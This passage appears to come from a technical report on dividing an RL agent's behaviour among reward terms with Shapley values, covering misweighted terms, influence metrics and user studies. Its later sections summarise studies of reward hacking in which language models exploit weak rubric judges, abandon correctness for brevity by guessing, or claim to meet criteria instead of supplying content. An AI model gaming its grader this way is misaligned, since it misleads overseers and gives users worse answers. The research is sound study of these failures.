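The first test used a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with eight features and 53 states, small enough to calculate the true values. The mean squared errors fell below 0.01, but they were higher when the share network learned from estimated rather than exact coalition values. In a separate grid task, the amount of training needed grew with the number of states but hardly at all with the number of features.

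In versions of Mastermind with 24 to 36 features, the largest with at least 280 billion states, the coalition-value network converged after 1.1 to 1.3 million updates and the share network after 0.7 to 0.8 million. Beechey and Şimşek could not compare the networks' outputs with the true values. A low training loss for the share network shows only that it fits the estimated coalition values, which may be wrong.

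They also tried training the explanations while the agent was still learning. With one or two explanation updates per policy update, errors rose sharply when the policy changed quickly. With ten or fifty, errors stayed fairly low.

The share network would work for reward terms without modification, since its training objective applies to any game. It would save little computation for Lunar Lander, where averaging the marginal contributions is already fast, but it could help with a reward of 20 or 30 terms. The finding that errors in coalition values pass into the shares also applies to reward terms.

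The method for learning coalition values over state features does not work for reward terms. When a state feature is missing, the method averages over the states that match the known features, and a network can learn that average from examples. Beechey and Şimşek found that they could replace the coalition-value network with a single randomly drawn matching state, which halved the training time. Removing a reward term creates a new optimisation problem, which drawing a random state does not solve. For reward terms, a weight-conditioned policy is the closer equivalent.

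One advantage of reward terms is that a designer can check the estimates by retraining the lander on each term alone, on each set of eight terms and on the full set, which takes 19 runs per seed. These runs give each term's stand-alone and leave-one-out effects, which are the two marginal contributions with the largest weights in its Shapley value. They also test the conditioned policy on single-term coalitions, where it is most likely to be wrong.

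## Finding terms with the wrong weight

A misweighted term has more or less say over the agent's choices than the designer intended. A designer could look for one as follows:

1. Write down how much say each reward term should have.
2. Choose a set of states. In each one, compare the agent's preferred action with its second choice.
3. Divide each preference among the terms, using either the reward difference explanation (RDX) or the Shapley values of the re-optimised game.
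4. Combine the shares across states and compare them with the intended say.
5. Change one weight, retrain the agent and measure again.

Nobody appears to have run this whole test with Shapley values, but researchers have carried out parts of it with simpler measures.

### Combining shares without cancellation

A term can favour the chosen action in one state and oppose it in the next, so its signed shares may cancel when summed across states. In this invented example, a delivery robot faces four choices.

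| State | Progress | Safety | Energy | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | −4 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | −4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Average size | 4 | 4 | 1 | |

Progress ranks last by signed average, behind energy. The last row ignores the signs, and in that row progress matters as much as safety. Dividing each average size by their total of 9 gives progress and safety a 44% share each and energy 11%.

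Another approach is to count the choices that would reverse if a term were removed. With a fixed policy, removing progress reverses the choice in states 1 and 3, removing safety reverses it in states 2 and 4, and removing energy reverses none. These counts are easier to explain than percentages, but they don't show how close each choice was.

When the designer averages sizes, errors in the estimates no longer cancel. If a term's true share is always 0 but its estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, its average size will be about 0.8 points, however many states the designer samples. The designer can correct for this by learning two independent sets of term values for the same policy and multiplying each term's two estimates in each state. If the errors are independent and average zero, the average product equals the average squared share, and its square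 root measures the term's typical size.

Moving reward between terms also inflates their average sizes. In the earlier corridor example, adding offsetting constants to safety and progress moved 23.9 points between them without changing the robot's behavior. Both terms could then appear to dominate, so a designer should check for offsetting constants first.

### Changing the weight

Suppose the designer wanted safety's share to be 60% instead of 44%. If the policy and the states stay the same, multiplying the safety weight by k multiplies the safety term's average size by k, so its share becomes 4k/(4k + 5). This reaches 60% when k is 1.875. The new weight would also reverse the robot's choices in states 1 and 3, where the rest of the reward had outweighed safety.

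This calculation gives only a starting point for retraining. A robot trained with the heavier penalty may choose routes that avoid hazards, and then its two best actions will rarely differ in safety. The safety term's share could therefore fall because the heavier penalty worked. To separate the effect of the new weight from the effect of visiting different states, the designer can measure the shares in both the original states and the states that the retrained robot visits.

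A term's influence can also change during training while its weight stays fixed. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained language models to call software tools with one reward for correctness and another for format. The correctness reward levelled off after about 25 to 30 steps, and the format reward began to rise quickly only after that. A reward that is nearly the same for every answer gives little training signal, so they set each weight in proportion to the reward's standard deviation divided by its mean. With group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), this raised accuracy from 32.6% to 33.5% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 36.3% to 36.4% for one with 3 billion. The gains are small, but the training curves show why a single measurement at the end of training can miss a term that mattered earlier.

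### Shaping terms in Lunar Lander

The best-known finding of this kind is that shaping terms mainly determined the decisions of the landers trained by Juozapaitis and colleagues. Their example compares firing the main engine with doing nothing in one state near the pad, where the velocity and distance terms mattered far more than the crash penalty. They say other decisions were generally similar but give no count or average over states.

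This does not necessarily mean the weights are wrong. The lander's shaping is not an exact potential difference, because the code leaves out the discount and replaces the last reward, so the shaping's true RDX need not be zero. Designers sometimes skip the discount, according to lecture slides from Brown University (2024).

We can work out what the inexact version rewards. Let Φ be the potential of one shaping term, such as −100 times the distance from the pad. Over an episode of N steps whose last reward is replaced, the term's discounted sum is

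−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + … + γᴺ⁻³Φ(s_{N−2})] + γᴺ⁻²Φ(s_{N−1}).

The first part is the same for every action, so it cancels when we compare two actions. The weights on the remaining potentials add up to 1, so the term's RDX is the difference between two weighted averages of future potentials. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Juozapaitis and colleagues used, the distance term gives the lander a real incentive to be near the pad soon, and the velocity term gives it a real incentive to slow down soon.

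That incentive may still be small for a single choice. Suppose firing the engine makes the craft slower by 0.05, in the simulator's units, for ten steps, after which the two flights are identical. The velocity term adds 5 points more at once but subtracts most of them later, leaving an advantage of about 0.5 points. If the learned RDX were close to 5 points, the network would probably have learned the early gain without the later loss. Juozapaitis and colleagues checked their term values against exact ones in CliffWorld but not in Lunar Lander. A designer could check the Lunar Lander values by running the simulator many times from the same state with each action and adding up the rewards for each term.

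The crash penalty's small influence plausibly has a cause other than a wrong weight. The simulator runs at 50 frames per second, and an RDX assumes that the trained policy takes over after the action being compared. A good lander can usually correct one poor choice a fiftieth of a second later, so its chance of crashing hardly changes. The landers in question did land safely and consistently. In the ten training runs by MacGlashan and colleagues, the crash penalty's influence started high and then decreased, which they interpret as the agent first learning to avoid crashes.

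The finding is therefore a reason to test the shaping terms, but it does not show that their weights are wrong. The designer could replace the terms with exact shaping, retrain the agent and compare the landings. If the retrained agent landed just as well, the extra incentive to approach and slow down early was unnecessary.

### Measuring how far a term moves the action

An RDX compares two actions, but an agent with continuous controls has infinitely many to choose from. MacGlashan and colleagues' influence metric instead measures how far the agent's action would move without a given term. Its ideal form for term i in state s is

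I*ᵢ(s) = ‖π*(s) − π*₋ᵢ(s)‖,

where π* is the optimal policy for the full reward, π*₋ᵢ is the optimal policy without term i, and the bars denote the length of the difference. If removing a term moved a lander's main throttle from 0.9 to 0.6 and left its side engines alone, the influence would be 0.3.

This form requires a separately trained agent for each missing term, so MacGlashan and colleagues make two approximations. The first keeps the current policy's term values and compares the best action under all of them with the best action when term i is left out:

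‖argmax Q(s, a) − argmax Q₋ᵢ(s, a)‖, where Q₋ᵢ is the weighted sum of the other terms' values.

Finding the best action takes a lot of computation, and the result is sensitive to noise. The second approximation therefore replaces the search with a small step uphill from the agent's current action ā. The gradient ∇Q is the direction in which the value rises fastest, and λ sets the size of the step. The starting point ā cancels, which leaves

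Iᵢ(s) = λ‖∇Q(s, ā) − ∇Q₋ᵢ(s, ā)‖.

The two totals differ only by wᵢQᵢ, so the formula simplifies to

Iᵢ(s) = λ|wᵢ| × ‖∇Qᵢ(s, ā)‖.

A term's influence is its weight times the slope of its value at the current action. Suppose a robot earns 1 point on every step for staying upright and will stay upright whatever it does next. With a discount factor of 0.99, that term is worth 100 points under every action, so its slope and its influence are both zero.

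MacGlashan and colleagues compare terms by their fractional influence, which is each term's influence divided by the sum of all the influences. If the agent's action already maximises the total value and is not at a limit such as full throttle, the weighted slopes must cancel. No term's slope can then be larger than the others' combined, so no term can have a fractional influence above 50%. With only two terms, each has exactly 50%, whatever the weights. MacGlashan and colleagues do not discuss this.

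For example, suppose a robot chooses a speed x between 0 and 10, with an energy cost of x²/2 and a lateness cost of (10 − x)²/2 multiplied by a weight.

| Lateness weight | Best speed | Lateness share, final formula | Lateness share, comparing best actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 7.5 | 50% | 75% |

Tripling the weight makes the robot faster, but the final formula doesn't show the change because the two slopes balance again at the new speed. The first approximation does show it, because removing the lateness term would now slow the robot by 7.5 instead of 5. The final formula is more informative during training, before the agent reaches the best action.

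### The fall penalty in Bipedal Walker Hardcore

MacGlashan and colleagues used influence to diagnose a problem in Bipedal Walker Hardcore, the two-legged walker's obstacle course. The reward has four terms, which reward forward progress and a steady head and penalize moving the joints and falling. An untrained walker is far more likely to fall than to walk. It can learn to avoid the falling penalty by standing still, and then it never learns to earn the reward for progress.

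Early in training, the fall penalty dominated the agent's decisions, and the predicted and actual returns from progress were both close to zero. The researchers therefore started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and raised it to 1 during training. They compared this schedule with a constant weight of 1 over ten runs. Agents trained with the schedule made more forward progress in the first 200,000 training steps, and progress dominated their decisions from early on.

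This is the closest published example of measuring a term's influence, changing its weight and measuring again. The second measurement is weaker evidence than it looks because the formula multiplies by the weight, so cutting the weight from 1 to 0.01 cuts the term's measured influence a hundredfold before the agent has learned anything. The agent's additional progress is better evidence because it doesn't come from the formula. It shows that a low initial penalty helped early learning, but not that a weight of 1 is wrong for the finished agent, which eventually learned a good policy without the schedule.

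Anyone repeating the experiment should also check the schedule for the weight. MacGlashan and colleagues write that the weight was close to 1 after a million training steps, but with their published constants it would reach 0.96 after about 5,100 steps.

### When one removal at a time gives a different ranking

All three versions of influence are leave-one-out measures, since each removes a single term from the full reward. In the final formula, removing term i changes the uphill step by λwᵢ∇Qᵢ whichever other terms are present, because gradients add. That change is therefore the term's Shapley value, and its length is the term's influence.

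The ideal form and the first approximation can rank terms differently from an average over orders, because the best action isn't always a sum of separate effects. For example, a robot might choose how far to stay from a cliff edge under the two penalties from the earlier case, each of which suffices alone. The progress term, which is always present, would on its own keep the robot at the edge. Either penalty, or both together, moves it 4 metres away, and a wind term adds 1 metre.

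| Term | Leave-one-out effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| First cliff penalty | 0 m | 2 m |
| Second cliff penalty | 0 m | 2 m |
| Wind | 1 m | 1 m |

The two cliff penalties account for 4 of the 5 metres, but removing one term at a time makes wind look like the only term that matters. A designer who wants to know which concerns determine the robot's position should therefore use the Shapley value or remove both penalties together.

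### Can people read these displays?

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested bar charts of term values on 124 people with no training in AI. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game with six reward terms, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. One group saw only the game. The others also saw the reward bars, maps of what the agent's networks responded to, or both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which object the agent would attack before seeing its choice and any explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions.

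Only the group with both displays gave significantly better descriptions than the group with neither. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars scored significantly higher than people who had not. Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent expected heavy losses from attacking its own side, even though it almost never made such attacks. This was a real fault in the agent's values, which it had learned with decomposed Sarsa, so they included losses from the random attacks it made while exploring.

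Predictions improved less consistently. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both displays was the least accurate and the group with neither was the most accurate. The group with both displays also ran out of time more often than the other three groups combined, and some of its participants said it was hard to work out which factor mattered.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) used a task closer to the weight test. Participants saw agents trained with different priorities and judged, for each pair of reward terms, which one the agent prioritized or whether it was indifferent. One study used a driving game and had 127 participants after screening, and the other used *Ms. Pac-Man* and had 159. Only some participants saw reward bars. The researchers also varied whether the states shown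 were sampled at random or selected because the choice of action mattered most in them.

Reward bars significantly improved how accurately participants judged agents' priorities in both studies, while showing important states instead of randomly sampled ones helped overall only in *Ms. Pac-Man*. For a driving agent that received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, participants judged the priorities correctly 55% of the time when they saw bars for important states, 44% when they saw bars for randomly sampled states, and 18% to 26% without bars. The bars had little effect on how confident or satisfied participants felt, so a designer can't rely on users' impressions to tell whether a display works.

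These results are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence that people can detect a wrong weight than the accuracy figures suggest. The agents used the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), which estimates each term's value under a separate policy for that term instead of the agent's own policy. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the researchers decided the correct answers partly by looking at the action values, which the bars also showed. Those bars covered only the chosen action, so participants couldn't tell a term that drove the choice from one that was equally large for every action.

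The same study shows why weights are a poor guide to priorities. The *Ms. Pac-Man* agent with equal weights on every term gave the highest priority to ordinary pills because the maze contains far more of them, even though each was worth only 1 point, compared with 5 for a power pill and at least 20 for a ghost.

### Deciding how much say a term should have

A large share can be right for the states in the sample. Distance and speed should affect a lander's choices for most of its descent, and safety should dominate beside a cliff. A small share can also be misleading when a term matters only in rare, dangerous states. Suppose the crash penalty contributes 20 points in one state out of 100 and nothing elsewhere, while the position term contributes 2 points in every state. The crash penalty's share of the average sizes is only 9%, even if it decides the one choice that could destroy the lander.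 A designer should look at dangerous states separately.

The comparison also needs an intended share, which designers rarely write down and may not be able to judge from the reward function. In the user study in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), participants tried to pick reward functions that would improve an agent's policy. When they saw only the reward functions, 55% did no better than random choice.

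A designer may find it easier to state an acceptable trade than a percentage. If the designer would accept 60 seconds of delay to prevent one collision, and each second of delay subtracts 0.2 points from the reward, a collision should subtract 12 points, ignoring discounting. The designer can also list states in which one term should outweigh another, such as a fast descent close to the ground, and check whether removing the first term changes the agent's choice there.

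## Finding terms the agent exploits

A term can have exactly the say its designer intended and still be exploited. Researchers call such exploitation reward hacking.

### Reward hacking as a disagreement between two rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π under the training reward, and J*(π) its expected return under a true reward that expresses what the designer wants. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

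J(π) < J(π′) and J*(π) > J*(π′).

An agent that moves from π to π′ improves by the training reward and gets worse by the true one.

One example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a true reward of 1 point per room. A training reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never scores one set of rooms above another that has a higher true reward. A training reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though the true reward is higher for the two rooms.

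Few pairs of rewards are unhackable. If the agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, a pair is unhackable only if both rewards rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The condition is easier to meet for a finite list of policies. Nearly any training reward is therefore hackable in principle, but Skalse and colleagues stress that this does not guarantee an agent will hack it. A designer has to examine the trained agent's behavior to find out whether it does.

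### Why shares of the training reward cannot reveal it

The reward difference explanation (RDX) and the Shapley values of an action preference depend on the training reward, the environment and the policy, but not on the designer's true goal. Two designers with the same agent and different goals would therefore get the same results. For example, a lander that settles off the pad is exploiting the landing term if the designer wanted it on the pad, but not if the designer only wanted an undamaged craft.

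*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a small grid task that shows the same ambiguity. The agent is supposed to move a box upward, and one cell gives an extra 5 points. In one version, the agent gets the most reward by repeatedly pressing that cell and moving the box down. In another, it can collect the points and still move the box up. If the bonus received a large share of the attribution, that would be a warning in the first version but harmless in the second.

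Ranking terms by size can also mislead, because the largest contributors on hacked examples may be features that matter everywhere, such as helpfulness. *IR³* (2026), which reconstructs the reward behind a language model's behaviour and splits it into features, notes this problem and flags a feature only if its contribution is positive and more than two standard deviations above what is typical. This helps, but someone must first identify the hacked examples, which already requires a standard outside the reward.

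### A game scored by the true goal

The designer can bring in that standard by changing what the game measures. For each coalition C, train a policy π_C on the terms in C alone, then score it on the true goal measure:

g(C) = J*(π_C).

The reward terms are used to train the policy but not to compute the score, which could be the share of flights that end on the pad. The empty coalition gets the score of an untrained agent. Each number applies to a whole policy, whereas in the earlier games it applied to a preference in one state.

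In an invented example, a robot's reward has a task term and a bonus for passing checkpoints, and the measure of the true goal runs from 0 to 100.

| Terms used in training | True goal score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Task | 60 |
| Bonus | 5 |
| Both | 40 |

The task term adds 60 points if it comes first and 35 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 47.5. The bonus adds 5 if it comes first and subtracts 20 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is −7.5. The two values add up to the 40 points that the robot scores when it is rewarded with both terms.

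The bonus might account for much of the robot's training return, since the robot spends time collecting it. If the bonus has a positive share of the training return but a negative share of the true goal, that suggests the robot is exploiting it. If the robot trained on both terms also earns more total reward than the one trained on the task alone, the two policies meet the definition of a hackable pair.

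The interaction between the terms is

g(both) − g(task) − g(bonus) + g(none) = 40 − 60 − 5 + 0 = −25.

The bonus helps a little by itself but does harm by competing with the task, so the designer might give it only when the task succeeds. Removing the bonus would raise the score by 20 points.

A term can have a negative share without being exploited. A fuel penalty, for example, could have one because its weight is so high that the lander rarely fires an engine, or because it slows learning. The designer should check how the agent raises the term's value, for example by watching the episodes in which the agent earns the most from that term.

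### When two terms cause the same harm

Removing one term at a time can miss an effect that either of two terms can cause on its own, as with the two cliff penalties. Suppose the designer keeps the task term in every coalition and treats two bonuses as the players. The table gives true goal scores for two hypothetical robots.

| Bonuses present | Either bonus causes the harm | Only both together cause it |
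|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 60 |
| First | 40 | 60 |
| Second | 40 | 60 |
| Both | 40 | 40 |

If either of two bonuses is enough to lower the score from 60 to 40, and adding the other lowers it no further, then removing just one from the full reward leaves the score at 40, so each looks harmless. The Shapley value assigns −10 to each bonus, because it averages the 20-point drop when that bonus is added first with the zero change when it is added second.

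When the harm occurs only with both bonuses present, each also receives −10, but here deleting either one restores the score to 60. The two robots can be distinguished by the interaction between the bonuses, which is +20 when either bonus alone causes the full harm and −20 when the harm requires both.

The equal split can also assign blame to a well-designed term, so the Shapley value doesn't identify which term the designer wrote badly. Suppose a cleaning robot earns one bonus when its dust sensor reads clean and another for cleaning along the walls. The sensor also reads clean when something covers it. The wall bonus leads the robot under the curtains, where it discovers that a covered sensor still earns the bonus and stops cleaning. If it is trained without the wall bonus, it never discovers this. The exploit requires both bonuses, so each receives half of the blame, although only the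 sensor bonus is faulty.

Keeping the task term in every coalition also affects the result. If the task term were a third player, and every policy trained without it scored 0, each bonus in the first robot would receive only about −3.3, because the Shapley value would also average over coalitions with no task performance for the bonuses to reduce.

### Criteria that a judge credits wrongly

The most detailed evidence from 2026 is about language models trained with rubrics. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for answering a prompt, such as naming a drug's side effects. Another model, the judge, checks which criteria an answer meets. The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met, so each criterion is a reward term.

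In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured exploitation criterion by criterion. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong judge. Every 25 training steps, they found the criteria that the judge had begun to credit and asked three stronger models from different companies to check them. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three reject.

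| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The most common error was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. The rate is probably an underestimate because it counts only credit that all three reference models rejected. Each configuration had only one training run, but the rise under the weak judge also appeared in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

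A model can legitimately earn credit on a criterion while its answers get worse, so the exploitation rate doesn't measure whether rewarding that criterion improved the answers. Mahmoud and colleagues found this in the medical model trained with the strong judge. Judges that saw the rubric preferred its answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts, but judges from the same three models preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't see the rubric. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

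### Higher coverage and worse advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closer to the true-goal game because it scores models on criteria that were not used in training. Practising clinicians wrote these criteria, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. The paper compares the resulting scores with rubric coverage, the kind of score that training raises. A separate model judged both.

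The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on medical rubrics and averaged the results over three seeds. They also changed how the reward combined the criteria without rewording any of them.

| Training reward | Rubric coverage | Physician criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of the criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum, with half the response limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
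| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

When the reward was a plain sum of its terms, coverage rose by 5.5 points and the score on the physicians' criteria fell by 28.1 points. The trained model answered a question about a baby with a fever in more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. Limiting the response length made answers 42% shorter but reversed almost none of the drop in the physicians' score.

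In a test on the untrained model's answers, naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a paraphrase could change it. This suggests that an answer could make up for a missing recommendation by naming relevant items.

Mahmoud and colleagues had attributed the same kind of reversal to what their rubrics left out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to summing the criteria's scores. Grouping the original criteria recovered about a third of the loss, and scoring the whole list at once recovered 38%, so the paper's results are consistent with both explanations. The same criteria also did less damage when they were combined differently, so a Shapley value would describe a criterion together with the rule for combining them.

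### Training on random subsets of criteria

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on coalitions of criteria, though it does not call them coalitions. Each training step removes a random part of the rubric and calculates the reward from what remains. Every answer to the same prompt is scored with the same reduced rubric. The aim is to stop the model from relying on one easily satisfied criterion, such as "well-organised", which appears in rubrics for many prompts.

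Two judges scored Qwen3-8B during training: the one used to train it and a stronger one that it never trained against. With the full medical rubric, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The table gives the stronger judge's average scores over steps 400 to 600, on questions from other datasets.

| Criteria removed at each step | Medicine | Science |
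|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

All three conditions reached similar peak scores during training, so the benefit came mainly from a smaller decline after the peak. Removing 60% of the medical criteria was slightly worse than removing none. Yang and colleagues ran each condition once, so the 1-to-2-point gains in medicine are less convincing than the 6-to-7-point gains in science.

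A variant called Block Dropout addresses a problem similar to the one with the two redundant bonuses. If two criteria reward the same thing, removing each independently half the time removes both on only a quarter of the steps. On the other steps, at least one of them still rewards the shortcut. Block Dropout removes similar criteria together, so both are absent on half the steps. It raised the stronger judge's score further in both subjects and at all three model sizes tested.

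The experiment trains a single model on random subsets of the criteria in turn, so the model's final score does not measure the effect of any one subset and cannot be divided among the criteria. To calculate Shapley values, a designer would have to keep each subset fixed for a whole training run.

### Drift toward the easier reward

Exploitation can occur even when no term is defective. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding two sensible rewards can lead a model to abandon the harder one. The paper's theory covers symmetric rules for combining rewards, which treat the rewards interchangeably, as an equally weighted sum does.

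Suppose a model can guess briefly or work out an answer, and earns 1 point for being correct and 1 for being brief. A guess is always brief and is correct 10% of the time. A worked answer is correct 91% of the time and brief 10% of the time. Guessing therefore earns more on average, 1.10 points compared with 1.01. If the true goal weights correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, the guess is worth only 0.19 and the worked answer 0.83.

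Li and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model with one prompt, the average update of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) leads to the easier behaviour from any starting point. They then trained models on mathematics problems, with one reward for correct answers and another for answers shorter than 200 tokens. The table gives the percentage of problems solved within four attempts.

| Training reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Answer length, Qwen3-4B |
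|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 14.0% | 7.6% | 497 tokens |
| Correctness | 48.1% | 63.4% | 310 tokens |
| Correctness plus brevity | 13.8% | 22.0% | 9 tokens |
| Brevity counted only if correct | 45.3% | 58.1% | 175 tokens |

When the two rewards were added together, the models wrote a guess in an answer box. Rewarding brevity only for correct answers, much like the conditional reward used with GDPO, prevented this with a loss of 3 to 5 percentage points. Li and colleagues call their version trust-anchored gating.

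Lowering the weight of the easier reward did not reliably fix the problem. In another test, the second reward was given for any negative final answer, though only about 5% of problems had a negative correct answer. At every weight tried from 0.1 to 0.5, the smaller model eventually gave negative answers nearly 100% of the time. When no answer in a group is correct, all differences in reward come from the second reward. GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, so in those groups a small weight affects the update as much as a large one.

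### What Shapley values would add

None of these four studies calculates Shapley values for its rewards or criteria. The mathematics experiment comes within one score of doing so. It gives the results for no training, correctness alone and both rewards. The missing number is b, the percentage of problems solved after training on brevity alone. For Qwen3-4B, brevity's Shapley value in percentage points is

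½[(b − 7.6) + (22.0 − 63.4)] = ½(b − 49.0).

Brevity's share is therefore negative unless training on brevity alone would teach the model to solve more than 49% of the problems. That is very unlikely, since a model can earn the whole brevity reward by guessing. If training on brevity alone raised the share of problems solved from the untrained model's 7.6% to 22%, the same as training on both rewards, brevity would receive −13.5 points and correctness +27.9. The interaction between the two rewards would be −55.8 points.

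Li and colleagues train short runs on each reward alone and trust the reward that moves the model least from its starting behaviour. On mathematics, the second reward moved the model 2.8 to 23 times as far per token as correctness did. This test does not require a measure of the true goal, though they warn that a small movement does not guarantee a good reward.

For rubrics, the players would have to be kinds of criteria, since each prompt has its own list. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria into five kinds: those that reward facts, reward safety warnings, reward style, require correct statements, or forbid something. Five kinds form 32 coalitions, but the empty one is the untrained model, so one seed would take 31 training runs. Scoring each model on the physicians' criteria would show whether rewarding safety warnings does harm by itself or only when the reward also favors long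 lists of facts. The existing studies show that the combined reward fails, but do not divide the loss among the kinds of criteria.

### Missing terms and faults outside the reward

The game divides a score among only the terms that the designer included, so a missing term gets no share. Suppose the cleaning robot has time to clean either the attic or both other rooms, and is rewarded only for the attic. It cleans the attic and scores 1 on the true goal, while an untrained robot scores 0. The attic term receives a share of +1, which doesn't show that the robot could have scored 2 by cleaning the other two rooms. The designer would discover this only by adding a term for another room as a new player.

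Rubrics have a similar gap. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% went to checking that statements were true or that unwanted content was absent. If answers become long and inaccurate, Shapley values may attribute the change to the criteria that reward including facts, when the rubric needs a penalty for false statements.

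The fault may also lie outside the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes hacking that exploits a flawed reward from hacking that exploits a bug or omission in the environment, though it notes that the boundary is fuzzy. If a simulator lets a robot pass through a wall, a reasonable progress term could receive a negative share for leading the robot there. In that case, it would be better to fix the wall than to delete the term.

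### Judges that make the same mistake

A program can rarely measure the designer's true goal, and a substitute measure can fail in the same way as the reward. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on science rubrics after teaching it to copy answers from a larger model. It learned to write that its response met the criteria instead of supplying the content. The judge gave it an average score of 0.830. When the same judge regraded the suspicious responses with instructions to ignore such claims, the average fell to 0.404. A Shapley calculation based on the original judge's scores would have counted much of the exploit as progress toward the goal.

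Using a different judge is safer, but the result can still depend on which judge is used. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* asked two models to compare answers without a rubric. In medicine, both preferred the untrained model's answers. In science, one preferred them in 1.2% of pairs and the other in 90.3%, so the choice of judge could reverse the sign of the combined effect. A designer should check the judge against people's judgments on a sample of answers, including some from the policies that appear to exploit the reward.

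### Exploits that do not return

Each coalition of reward terms requires a new policy, which may not learn the exploit under investigation. Wang and colleagues applied the same rubric training to two models, one that had first learned by copying answers and one that had first learned from a larger model's feedback on its own answers. Automatic checks flagged claims of compliance or similar language in 75.2% of the first model's responses and 1.7% of the second's. A designer should therefore train every coalition's policy from the same starting checkpoint as the agent being studied.

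The exploit may still appear in only some runs. Suppose the checkpoint robot discovers it in half of the runs with both terms, scoring 40 when it does and 60 when it doesn't. The average score is then 50, and the bonus's Shapley value changes from −7.5 to −2.5. Averaging would obscure the 20-point loss in half of these runs, so the designer should also report how often the exploit appeared.

The length of training also matters. In the medical runs by Yang and colleagues, the stronger judge's score was still rising at step 200, so a designer who stopped training every coalition there might find no negative shares. Scoring each policy at several points during training would show when a term begins to do harm. This would require more evaluation but no further training.
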